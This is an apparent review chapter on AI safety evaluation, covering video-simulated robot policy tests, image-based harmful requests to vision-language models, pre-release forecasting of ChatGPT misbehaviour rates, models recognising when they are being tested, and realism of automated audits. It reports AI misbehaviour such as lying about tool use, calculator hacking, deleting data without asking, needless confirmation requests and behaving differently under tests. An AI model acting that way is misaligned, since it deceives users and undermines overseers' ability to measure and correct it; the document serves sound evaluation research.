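### Robots in generated video

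A robot's policy is the model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. Testing a policy on physical robots is slow, and testing what it does near a person's hand can be dangerous. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a simulated substitute. The team further trained the video generator Veo 2 on robot recordings so that it could predict what four cameras would show after a given movement. The policy responds to the predicted views with another movement, Veo predicts the next views, and the cycle continues for eight seconds.

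The team checked the simulator with more than 1,600 physical trials. In the main comparison, eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot attempted five tasks, such as putting a snack bar into a lunch bag, in 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Each simulation began with the camera images from the matching physical scene. People judged whether the robot succeeded. The simulator ranked the eight versions accurately, but it predicted lower success rates than the physical robots achieved.

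To measure errors in ranking, Choromanski and colleagues used a score called mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV. For n policies with real success rates R,

MMRV = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ vᵢⱼ

where vᵢⱼ is |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| if the simulator puts policies i and j in the wrong order and 0 if it does not. Each policy thus contributes its worst ranking error, measured by how far apart the two policies really are. A score of 0 means there are no such errors. Unlike Kendall's τ, MMRV hardly penalises a swap between two nearly equal systems. In the meme study, for example, τ between generated scenes and memes is only 0.6 for the five models, but the MMRV of their harmful-reply rates is about 0.014.

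The team also tested unfamiliar conditions by using an image editor to change the background, add a small or large soft toy, or introduce a new object for the robot to handle. They then recreated the edited scenes with real objects. For the best policy, the simulator correctly predicted that new objects would lower the success rate most, followed by new backgrounds. Predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.86 and an MMRV of 0.06. But the correlation is based on only four kinds of change, and four pairs of unrelated numbers would reach 0.86 about 7% of the time.

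The videos also showed why the policy failed. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, it reached instead for a banana, which was more familiar. An evaluator can use this information even if the predicted success rate is wrong.

For the safety tests, the researchers generated scenes containing a hazard and an ambiguous instruction. In one, a person's hand was near a red block, and the simulated robot touched the hand when told, "Quick, grab the red block!" In another, the robot closed a laptop that had scissors lying on it. The team repeated both tests with real props, and the physical robot behaved in the same unsafe way.

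These two cases show that generated video can reveal dangerous behaviour that also occurs in reality, but not how reliably it predicts such behaviour. The researchers do not report how many simulated dangers they tried to reproduce, or whether the physical robot was ever unsafe in a scene where the simulated one was safe.

The simulator's low success rates could make a policy look either more or less safe than it is. Veo is poor at simulating contact between objects, especially small ones, and sometimes makes an object appear from nowhere. Such an error might make a safe policy seem to knock something over. It could also hide a danger, because the scissors do no damage if the simulated gripper fails to close the laptop. A simulator that underestimates how often robots complete their tasks may therefore also underestimate how often they complete harmful ones.

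### Why the gap can go either way

Pictures that carry part of a harmful request have two effects on a vision-language model. They tell the model what the user wants, which it has to know before it can give harmful help, and they give it a reason to refuse. A clearer picture can strengthen both effects. Zhang and colleagues' results for images with and without writing show how the balance can change:

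| Model | Failures on original set, without and with text | Refusals on rebuilt set, without and with text |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 21%, 58% | 5%, 8% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 19%, 40% | 7%, 9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 23%, 33% | 21%, 28% |

In the original set, the harmful phrase appeared below the generated scene, and adding it made all three models fail more often. In the rebuilt set, the phrase was part of the scene, for instance on a sign, and adding it made the same models refuse slightly more often. For GPT-4o mini, the refusal rate rose from 61% to 78%. The two sets use different measures, so only the direction of the change can be compared. The original pictures may have been so unclear that models needed the text to understand the request, while the rebuilt ones may have already conveyed it, so that the text mainly made the harm more obvious.

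The balance also depends on the model's ability. On MIS, GPT-4o failed on 46% of the easy items and 65% of the hard ones, probably because it understood the questions but missed the less obvious danger. Idefics3, a smaller open model, failed on 92% of the easy items and 81% of the hard ones. But its share of irrelevant or incomplete replies rose from 8% to 16%, so some of its apparent improvement came from confusion. If generated pictures are harder to interpret than photographs, they could make a capable model look less safe and a weak one look safer.

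An evaluator can check for such confusion by asking the model to describe the real and generated versions of each picture and comparing the descriptions. The evaluator should ask in a separate conversation, because describing a picture can change what the model does next, as it did in the meme study.

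## How well do pre-release tests predict what a model does with real users?

Before releasing a model, a developer wants to know how often it will misbehave with real users. Williams and colleagues tested whether OpenAI could forecast these failure rates using a method called deployment simulation, in which the unreleased model answers real messages that users sent to its predecessor. OpenAI can check the forecasts once people start using the new model.

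### Replaying old conversations

Suppose model X is about to replace model Y. The researchers randomly sample messages that users sent to Y. For each one, they delete everything that came after it in the conversation and call what remains the prefix. If a user told Y about their hay fever, received advice and then asked about doubling the dose, the prefix ends with that question. X then writes the next reply under conditions that imitate ChatGPT as closely as possible.

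Next, the researchers automatically search X's replies for kinds of misbehaviour they were not already tracking. They add any new kinds to their list, settle the grading instructions for each kind and have a language model grade the replies. The share of replies graded as bad is their forecast. After the release, the same model uses the same instructions to grade a sample of X's replies to real users.

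X writes only one reply in each conversation, so the simulation cannot show how X and a user would influence each other during an hour-long conversation. In early experiments, simulating several exchanges did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

Using the same grader before and after release makes the comparison fair, but it also hides the grader's errors. If the grader misses half of all hateful replies each time, the forecast could match the rate measured after release exactly, even though both are half the true rate.

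The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 200,000 came from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 from GPT-5.4. All four were "Thinking" versions, which reason in writing before they reply. The study excluded conversations with attached files, such as photographs, for technical reasons. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involved harmful content, such as hate or help with violence. Most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results or claiming to be working in the background.

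### Will a failure become more or less common?

The easiest prediction is whether a rate will rise or fall. Williams and colleagues compared their method with Challenging Prompts, a set of real requests that earlier models handled badly. OpenAI reports results on these prompts in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models.

The comparison covered nine kinds of harmful content across three releases, which gave 27 changes to predict. In 13 of these, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of the 13 (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54%).

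Three of the six cases that Challenging Prompts got wrong were about extremism, because its extremism prompts never produced a failure and so could not show a change. Without extremism, the simulation's lead narrows to 9 out of 10 correct against 7 out of 10 for Challenging Prompts. In the 14 cases where the real rate changed by less than a factor of 1.5, the simulation was right 8 times and Challenging Prompts 9 times, which is little better than guessing.

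Both tests used messages from real users, so comparing them tells us more about how researchers select prompts than about whether synthetic prompts work. Selection has a large effect. GPT-5.4 failed on 21% of the challenging harassment prompts but produced harassment in 0.06% of its replies to users. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that error rates on challenging prompts do not represent average traffic.

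Selecting challenging prompts can also make a test show a change in the wrong direction. When GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5, the failure rate on challenging prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, but the rate in real use fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies.

Williams and colleagues chose Challenging Prompts as a strong example of existing tests, reasoning that real prompts should predict real behaviour at least as well as synthetic ones. That is plausible, but they did not test it. A synthetic set written to match ordinary requests might have predicted real behaviour better than a real set chosen for its difficulty.

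### Forecasting the rate itself

In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the forecast rates were roughly right for most kinds of misbehaviour. The median multiplicative error was 1.5 across all the releases, and the largest errors were roughly ten times as big. The forecasts had a correlation of 0.91 with real rates, partly because some failures are much more common than others.

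But somebody with no test at all could have assumed that GPT-5.4 would fail as often as GPT-5.2. Williams and colleagues predicted that their simulation would do better than this assumption, and it did not. They scored each forecast p against the K failures that they found in N real replies:

score = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

A lower score means that the forecast gave a higher probability to the observed number of failures. The simulation scored better than the assumption of no change for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was slightly worse. The published rates for GPT-5.4 also show little difference, with a median multiplicative error of about 1.5 for both forecasts.

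The table shows seven of the 20 forecasts, with all rates per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
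| Using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools three times as often as GPT-5.2, an increase that assuming no change would have missed. It also predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half, but they became more common. The 21-fold error is in the last row, which OpenAI calls calculator hacking. The simulation predicted a sharp fall, but the rate tripled, so assuming no change would have been wrong by a factor of only about 3. For harmful content, the forecasts were too low in eight of the eleven categories, which is the more dangerous direction for a company deciding whether to release a model.

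A few common failures largely determine the average score. If fabricated facts had been excluded, the simulation would have scored better than assuming no change. The result is therefore weak evidence that the method is no better than that assumption, but it does not support the claim that the method is better.

Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did well where rates changed most. It beat the assumption of no change for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for only 3 of the other 9. But this split favours the simulation in the first group, because assuming no change is bound to do badly when the change is large. Developers also can't know before release which group a kind of misbehaviour will belong to.

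The developer can see when a forecast differs sharply from the old rate. Forecasts differed by more than a factor of two for five kinds of misbehaviour. The real rate then moved in the predicted direction for three of them: lying about tools, claiming real-world experiences and mentioning that a conversation might be a test. It moved the other way for fabricated facts and calculator hacking. Five cases are too few for a reliable success rate, but they show why a striking forecast needs checking before anyone acts on it.

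### How blind the forecasts were

The researchers made the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 without knowing the results, but made the other 40 after the fact, using data from earlier releases.

The researchers publicly filed a first set of GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then improved the simulation and filed a second set on 20 April, after the release but one day before anyone on the team looked at the results. The published analysis uses the second set.

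The researchers also corrected two mistakes after seeing the results. They had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7 per 100,000, which made the assumption of no change look much worse than it was. The second mistake had weakened the rate estimates from Challenging Prompts. The simulation's advantage over those estimates had a p-value of 0.13 with the March forecasts, 0.006 with the April ones and 0.047 after the correction. A p-value is the probability of an advantage at least this large if the two methods were equally good. Williams and colleagues say the 0.047 result should not be counted as confirming their hypothesis.

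Improving the simulation did not make every forecast more accurate. When OpenAI released GPT-5.4, it estimated that 99.9534% of the model's replies would comply with the harassment policy, or about 47 failures per 100,000 replies. The April forecast was 36.5 per 100,000, and the rate in use was 63.4. If the grading was the same throughout, the estimate made at release was closer to the rate in use.

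### Old conversations or an unrealistic environment?

A forecast can be wrong because people say different things to the new model than they said to the old one. It can also be wrong because the simulation differs from the real ChatGPT, for example in the software that runs the model or the results its tools return. Williams and colleagues call these prefix error and environment error.

They separated the two after the release by running GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own users. Let F be the simulated failure rate with GPT-5.2's conversations, G the simulated rate with GPT-5.4's conversations, and R the real rate. Then

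F/R = (F/G) × (G/R)

In F/G, the model and the simulated environment stay the same and only the conversations change, so this ratio gives the prefix error. In G/R, both rates come from GPT-5.4 with its own users' messages, so the ratio gives the environment error. The two errors can cancel out. If old conversations double the rate and the simulated environment halves it, the forecast will be exactly right despite both errors.

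The environment caused most of the largest errors, including most of the error on calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main problem was that their software differed from the system that serves ChatGPT. They have since fixed this.

Prefix error resembles mix shift. Environment error resembles style shift because the model treats the same message differently in different environments. The calculator forecast used only messages written by people, so real messages do not guarantee a realistic test.

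The small prefix errors support reusing old conversations, but GPT-5.4 followed GPT-5.2 by only a few months, and a model with a major new feature could attract quite different requests. Real rates of misbehaviour also vary from week to week. For the typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more while a single model was in use than it changed from one model to the next. Updates to the instructions that ChatGPT gives the model may cause some of this variation. Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from a long period, and now think that using only the most recent ones might have worked better.

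### From experiment to routine

OpenAI has since used the method for later models. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol compares a simulation of that model with one of GPT-5.5, instead of with GPT-5.5's real rates, so any error that affects both simulations equally cancels out.

OpenAI also estimated the environment error before the release by simulating GPT-5.5 on its own users' conversations and comparing the results with its real replies. The median multiplicative error was 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour such as deceiving the user. Most of the errors for harmful content were small enough to be noise, but several for misaligned behaviour were not.

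OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce about as much harmful content overall as GPT-5.5. It expected disallowed sexual content to rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and bad responses to users with mental health problems to fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI used a lenient statistical test, under which about one in ten unchanged categories would appear to have changed, and did not adjust for the number of categories.

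According to the same system card, OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because the simulation had changed too much. This is a serious gap, since the check after release distinguishes the method from other tests. In a forum post about the study, Williams and colleagues argue that safety evaluations should be "forecasts with post-release scorecards, not just obstacle courses." That requires a developer to keep the old measuring procedure running long enough to grade its predictions, even after building a better one.

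One forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol was checked against actual use. OpenAI replayed conversations to simulate how the model would behave as a coding agent for its own staff, with another model imitating the tools. OpenAI predicted more serious misbehaviour than with GPT-5.5, such as deleting stored data without asking. When staff began using GPT-5.6 Sol, monitoring found an increase of similar size. Some of the replayed conversations came from a nearly finished version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which made the forecast easier than one based only on the older model's conversations.

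For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but Astra mentioned the possibility of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% for the mix of models that had originally done them. When OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model mentioned a test, Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags. The results cover work inside OpenAI, and the company warns against treating them as a direct measure of safety for outside users.

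### Public conversations as a substitute

Researchers outside OpenAI can replay WildChat's public conversations from 2023 and 2024 instead of private logs. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply in 100,000 of these conversations. Predictions based on these replies were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for predictions based on recent private conversations.

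An outsider could learn roughly how common a failure is, but would find it harder to tell which of two models fails less often. Tests using WildChat data identified the model with the lower real failure rate 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

A model's written reasoning also helps a grader tell a lie from a mistake, but outsiders usually can't see it. When the researchers hid the reasoning, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from 2.5 to 3.1, although the difference could be due to chance.

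*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports a separate analysis of WildChat, covering five OpenAI models and 19 kinds of misbehaviour. Its figures are not directly comparable with those above because the models and categories differ. The correlation between WildChat rates and real rates was 0.65, and 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Ranking the models by WildChat rate and by real rate for each kind of misbehaviour gave an average rank correlation of 0.57, which is clearly better than chance but leaves many pairs of models in the wrong order.

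The analysis also shows that evaluators can find new failures using old conversations. WildChat's users talked to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, long before calculator hacking appeared. But when GPT-5.1 answered their messages, it used the browser as a calculator about as often as it did with its own users.

WildChat was much less accurate for six kinds of misbehaviour that Sheahan and Carroll associate with AI agents, including calculator hacking, lying about tools and misrepresenting finished work. They report multiplicative errors about 37 times as large for these six as for the rest. That is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 for all eight kinds of misaligned behaviour, which include the same six. A multiplicative error can't be less than 1, so an error 37 times as large as another must be at least 37. It is therefore unclear how much less accurate WildChat was on these six, but it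 also did significantly worse on them under a separate scoring method.

A likely reason is that many conversations in the collection were short. About two-thirds of those sampled had no more than two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. A model that edits files for hours has many more opportunities to claim work it has not done.

### WildChat and Petri rank models alike

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies. They had the models answer 10,000 of its prompts, then asked GPT-5.4 Thinking whether each reply contained anything misaligned, without giving it a list of bad behaviours. Each model's score was the share of its replies that GPT-5.4 Thinking flagged.

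The ranking based on WildChat closely matched the one based on published scores from Petri, Anthropic's automated auditor, although the two tests use very different conversations. WildChat consists mostly of short, everyday exchanges with real people, while Petri generates long, fictional conversations in which a model has a chance to deceive somebody, help with a crime or escape human control. For the 11 models with both scores, Spearman's ρ was 0.973, and 53 of the 55 pairs of models came in the same order. Moving one model by two places in one of two identical rankings would produce the same figures.

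Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations but do not know which is right. Conduct in ordinary conversations may reflect a model's general safety, so that a model that is honest about recipes is also less likely to deceive its operators. Or Petri's overall score may depend largely on ordinary failings, such as making things up, following instructions carelessly or agreeing too readily to bad requests. In that case both tests would measure general quality, and their agreement would provide little evidence about dangerous behaviour.

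The explanation based on general quality needs fewer assumptions. WildChat contains few situations in which a model could do anything drastic, and the judge counted faults of every kind. Release dates may also explain some of the agreement. Scores on both tests improved with newer models, and any measure that improves with each generation would rank the models similarly. Sheahan and Carroll even used release dates to identify the models behind some unlabelled points on the Petri chart. Comparing models released within a few months of one another would show how much agreement remains without this trend.

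Petri's separate scores could help decide between the explanations. If WildChat rankings matched Petri's scores for deception and resistance to oversight as closely as they match its overall score, ordinary conversations would seem to be informative about high-stakes conduct. If the rankings matched only the scores for common failings, an evaluator could not use WildChat to judge the more serious risks.

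Another concern is that the judge, an OpenAI model, may share the company's view of what a good reply looks like and favour its other models. Sheahan and Carroll repeated the grading with a different judge, o3, and the order changed in only 5 of the 105 pairs. But o3 is also an OpenAI model, so it may have the same bias. The match with Petri is better evidence against strong favouritism, since the Petri scores came from researchers at Anthropic, a competitor. A bias large enough to move OpenAI's models several places would probably have weakened that match. Bias could still have affected the four models that had no Petri score, or the size of the gaps between models.

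The rank correlation of 0.973 is much higher than the average of 0.57 between WildChat and real use, but it compares overall scores for models from several companies, and those models probably differ a lot. The 0.57 average covers individual kinds of misbehaviour, some very rare, in five models from one company. The high correlation suggests that a synthetic test and a test with real prompts can agree on which models generally behave better, but not that either test can distinguish between models that behave similarly.

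Sheahan and Carroll did not compare Petri's scores with real failure rates. For most of the models they could not have, because companies do not share their private logs with competitors, but each company could make the comparison for its own models. Williams and colleagues have asked other laboratories to measure how well public conversations predict their models' behaviour, partly because the WildChat conversations came from ChatGPT models and may predict the behaviour of OpenAI's newer models better than that of other companies' models.

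## Can models tell test material from real use, and by what signs?

A model that recognises a test might behave better in it than with real users. OpenAI counted how often GPT-6 Astra mentioned being tested. Such counts give only a minimum, because a model can suspect a test without mentioning it. Researchers therefore usually ask the model directly. They use "evaluation awareness" for both the ability to recognise a test and a model's stated belief that it is in one.

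### Asking whether a transcript is a test

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected transcripts of conversations, some from tests and some from real use, and showed each one to a model acting as a judge. The judge answered up to five questions about each transcript, drawn from a pool of 20. Some questions asked directly whether the conversation was an evaluation. Others were indirect, such as whether a subtly wrong answer would have hurt anyone. Each transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

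The usual summary of these scores is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

AUROC does not depend on how suspicious the judge is overall. A judge that called every transcript a test would catch all the tests but have an AUROC of only 0.5. This is useful because asking whether a transcript is a test can make a model suspicious. If the question raises every score equally, the transcripts stay in the same order and the AUROC does not change. But the question might raise suspicion more for some real transcripts than for obvious tests, which Li and colleagues could not measure. They also did not check whether a judge was deliberately giving low scores to transcripts it recognised as tests.

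Even an honest answer shows only what a model can do when told to look for a test. The same model may never consider that it might be in a test while fixing a bug.

### Newer models recognise more tests

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) made the first systematic measurement of whether models can tell tests from real use. Li and colleagues report that the study tested nine leading models on 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The highest AUROC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of models working as agents.

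Li and colleagues replaced many of the transcripts with newer ones. Their 746 transcripts include 413 from tests and 333 from sources such as published coding sessions and shared chatbot conversations. They asked 12 models to judge whether transcripts came from tests. AUROC ranged from 0.76, for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The study compared models over time for three companies, and each company's newer models did better. OpenAI's AUROC rose from 0.78 for GPT-4.1 to 0.83 for GPT-5.4, and Google's rose from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.87 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

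Results also depend on which questions the judge is asked. A set of questions that worked well for one model understated another's AUROC by up to 0.08, so Li and colleagues chose a separate set for each judge. Different questions can also draw opposite answers about the same transcript. For two sets of realistic software and office tasks, GPT-5.4 almost never gave measuring a model's performance as the motive. When asked where the same transcripts came from, it nearly always answered that they came from a benchmark, so a task can seem useful and still be recognisable as a test item.

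Some of the labels are also debatable. The conversations labeled real include 20 from an exercise in which people tried to provoke an Anthropic model into bad replies. A judge could reasonably call those conversations tests, but the scoring would count those answers as mistakes.

### The effect of who wrote the replies

The style of a chatbot's replies can affect whether a judge takes a real conversation for a test. To measure this, Li and colleagues had six models each judge real coding conversations from all six, with about 50 conversations for each pairing of judge and writer. Every judge gave its lowest scores to the conversations with Claude Opus 4.5, which averaged 0.41, compared with 0.53 for GPT models and 0.60 for Gemini models. The scores were high for every writer because all the conversations were real.

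Differences between the models that wrote the replies explained 11.25% of the variance in the scores (how widely the scores spread around their average). This figure should be zero if the judges respond only to whether a conversation is real.

Conversations with some models might look more real because people bring those models different tasks. To check this, Li and colleagues kept only the user's first message and followed it with either the original reply or a new one from the judge. With the new replies, the share of variance linked to the model that wrote the original reply fell from 2.8% to 1.0%, so most of the effect came from the style of the replies. Conversations with Claude had looked the most real, but its users' tasks looked the most like tests once the judge's replies replaced Claude's.

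If the real transcripts come from a mixture of chatbots, a model judging them may mistake an unfamiliar style for a sign of testing, which lowers its AUROC. When Li and colleagues partly corrected for which chatbot wrote each transcript, the AUROCs of six leading models rose by between 0.03 and 0.07. These changes are large enough to alter the models' ranking.

Which model wrote the conversation also matters for deployment simulation, which reuses an older model's conversations. Li and colleagues replaced between one and nine of the final messages, and the original writer still explained 8.4% to 11.3% of the variance. The earlier replies were probably still in the old model's style.

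### Tests, replays and real ChatGPT conversations

Williams and colleagues avoided this problem by using GPT-5.2 throughout. It wrote the replies in real ChatGPT conversations, in replays of conversations with its own users and in various traditional tests. Separate copies of GPT-5.2 then checked for recognition in three ways. One labelled each transcript as a test or real use. The others read GPT-5.2's private reasoning for remarks about how someone would oversee or grade its work, and for statements that it was in a safety test.

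| Sign of recognition | Traditional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Judge labelled the transcript a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Model reasoned about oversight or grading | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |
| Model stated that it was in a safety test | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |

On all three measures, the rate for replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones. The judge therefore labelled at most about 14% of the replays as tests, a far smaller share than for any of the traditional sets. Replays of GPT-5.2's conversations are a favourable case, however, because the earlier replies are in its own style. In a forecast for a new model, the earlier replies would not be in that model's style. Simulated tools may also look less natural than chat, which would fit GPT-6 Astra's frequent remarks about testing in replayed coding tasks.

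The gap between the first row and the others shows how much the result depends on the method. GPT-5.2 could identify almost every test when asked, but even in the alignment tests it volunteered that belief in at most about a quarter of transcripts. In some of the other transcripts, it may have suspected a test without saying so, and in others it may never have considered the question.

The tests included competition mathematics, software repair and attempts to catch a model scheming. Some were private, so GPT-5.2 could not have recognised them all from published copies. The judge's reasoning mostly cited obvious features of format, such as an exam-style question or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py. When it mislabelled real conversations as tests, the label often had some basis, because the users were trying out the model's abilities or wanted help with exam questions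 from school assignments.

As with the hate speech detectors, false alarms can outnumber correct detections when the target is rare. If one in every 1,000 conversations were a test and a model suspected conversations of being tests at the rates in the table, about 54 of every 55 it suspected would be real.

### Exam format or awareness of a test?

If a model recognises tests mainly by their layout, changing the layout should stop it from recognising them. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (Singh and Chaudhary, 2026) examined the reasons six small models gave for judging whether inputs were tests or real use. Another model sorted these reasons into four kinds described by Needham and colleagues: exam-like formatting, invented details such as a mock website, memory of a known benchmark, and reasoning about the purpose of the request.

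For models with fewer than 5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), formatting and invented details made up over 90% of the reasons the models gave. For models with about 12 billion or more, that share fell to around 60%, and memory and reasoning about purpose made up most of the rest. These figures describe only the stated reasons, which may not be what produced the models' answers.

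An experiment that changes the format gives better evidence. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, built four sets of prompts by combining two formats with two origins. For one set, a language model rewrote people's real chatbot requests as exam questions, for instance by adding four possible answers. Devbunova then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to separate ordinary benchmark questions from ordinary chat. The table shows what share of each set the probe labelled as tests:

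| Format | From a test | From real use |
|---|---|---|
| Exam-like | Benchmark questions: 98.8% | Rewritten chatbot requests: 94.5% |
| Conversational | Opening lines from a dialogue test: 0% | Chatbot requests: 0% |

The probe had learned to recognise exam questions, whatever their origin. When Devbunova had the real requests rewritten in a formal, academic tone without the exam layout, the probe labelled almost none of them as tests. It also labelled no prompts from the standard safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench as tests. An evaluator who used this probe to check whether a safety test looks like a test would get a falsely reassuring result.

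Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, used the same four sets to examine what models say when asked. They first gave 37 openly available models 500 chat transcripts from Needham and colleagues' collection, and 24 of the models did better than chance at telling tests from real use. The best was Qwen3-14B, with an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people and 0.789 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Extra training to follow instructions improved recognition by 0.05 to 0.17, while making a model ten times larger improved it by about 0.07 on average.

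Nayan and colleagues then ran most of the models on Devbunova's prompts, where the format no longer gave away the origin. Several models that had seemed able to recognise tests now did little better than chance, or worse:

| Model | AUROC on chat transcripts | AUROC with format and origin separated |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.676 | 0.508 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.675 | 0.459 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.667 | 0.541 |
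| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.644 | 0.491 |

The Gemma and Llama models correctly labelled over 90% of the benchmark questions but almost none of the real requests rewritten as exam questions. The highest AUROC in the second experiment, 0.622, came from a model with only 1 billion parameters. Models of that size had performed close to chance on the chat transcripts, so the result may be due more to luck than to an understanding of context.

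At least some apparent awareness of testing is therefore recognition of a format. The experiment may exaggerate how much, because its prompts contain few other clues. The opening line of a dialogue does not show that it came from a test, and a real request rewritten with four possible answers looks like an exam question. A careful person might do badly on these prompts too. The models were also small by current standards, and larger ones may make better use of evidence that long transcripts contain and single prompts lack, such as tools that behave strangely or a user who never gets distracted.

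### Better prompts in the same old story

Safety audits contain whole conversations, so a natural user message may not be enough to make an audit convincing. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism*, a post from Anthropic's Fellows Program, describes an experiment that tested this directly by giving Petri, the automated auditor, a tool for writing more natural user messages.

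Chatbots imitate their users poorly. One real request in WildChat begins "Make questions in tagalog about padrino system", with no greeting or explanation. The researchers therefore used a base model, which has learned to continue text but has not been trained to act as an assistant. They showed it many descriptions of requests, each followed by the real WildChat request it described. The model then wrote a request in the same style when given a new description.

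Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as the auditor, using this tool to hold conversations of up to 30 turns with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers ran each of five scenarios ten times to test for sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter users when it is bad for them. Another copy of Sonnet 4.5, acting as the judge, then compared every audit with 25 real WildChat conversations, one pair at a time, and tried to pick out the test. Many of the real users were in unusual or vulnerable situations, like the users in the scenarios. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge mistakes the audit for the real conversation, so 50% means it cannot tell them apart.

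When the judge saw only the first user message, the tool raised the win rate from 23% to 47%, almost chance level. When the judge saw whole transcripts, the tool did not improve the win rate.

The judge's written reasoning suggests why. It cited unrealistic user behaviour in 21% of transcripts without the tool and 7% with it. Even with the tool, it often cited an overly neat story. In one case, the reason given was that people in a real mental health crisis rarely follow such a tidy course or test the AI's reasoning so systematically. It also still cited harmful subject matter as a sign of a test.

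When the judge mistook a real conversation for a test, it often cited harmful content but rarely a neat story. The neat story is therefore an artifact of the auditor, which pursues a goal through each turn. Harmful content also occurs in real conversations, so it is a much less reliable sign of a test. This evidence comes from one judge's explanations, but it suggests that planning of the whole conversation is the next thing to improve.

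### Signs that come from the risk itself

In coding audits, a real setting improves realism more than natural messages do. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) let Petri copy real instructions, tool descriptions and software projects instead of inventing them. The realism win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8% in audits that tempted a model to cheat on an impossible debugging task.

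The same resources left the win rate near zero for a scenario in which a model learns that it will be shut down and has a chance to prevent it. Rewriting the scenario to be more detailed and plausible raised the win rate to 15.0%, and adding the real resources brought it to 19.3%. Few real office tasks include a warning that the model will be shut down, however convincing the files were.

Models can also mistake real conversations for tests. Kissane and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 pairs of real transcripts and asked which was the test. It tended to pick harmful WildChat conversations over routine coding sessions. Gemini 3 Pro showed less of this bias. When Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 answered real harmful requests without being asked whether they were tests, they mentioned a possible test about 1% of the time.

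Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, used the model under test to make its own audit more realistic. At each turn the auditor drafted four possible actions, a copy of the tested model criticised them, and the auditor revised them twice. The copy then chose the version that looked most like real use. Across four recent models, the realism win rate rose from 1–14% to 6–26%. A copy of the same model also judged the finished audits, so some of the gain may come from fitting the audits to that model's judgments. Removing every suspicious feature can also change what an audit tests.

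As the audits became more realistic, they matched their instructions less closely. Requests became less blunt and built up more gradually. This decline was greatest with GPT-5.5, whose criticism took account of the audit's specific purpose in about 9% of cases, compared with 49% for Claude Opus 4.8. Realism also improved in the audits that kept to their purpose, so departing from that purpose does not explain the whole gain. But an evaluator who looked only at the win rate could get a very believable conversation that no longer tested the intended risk.

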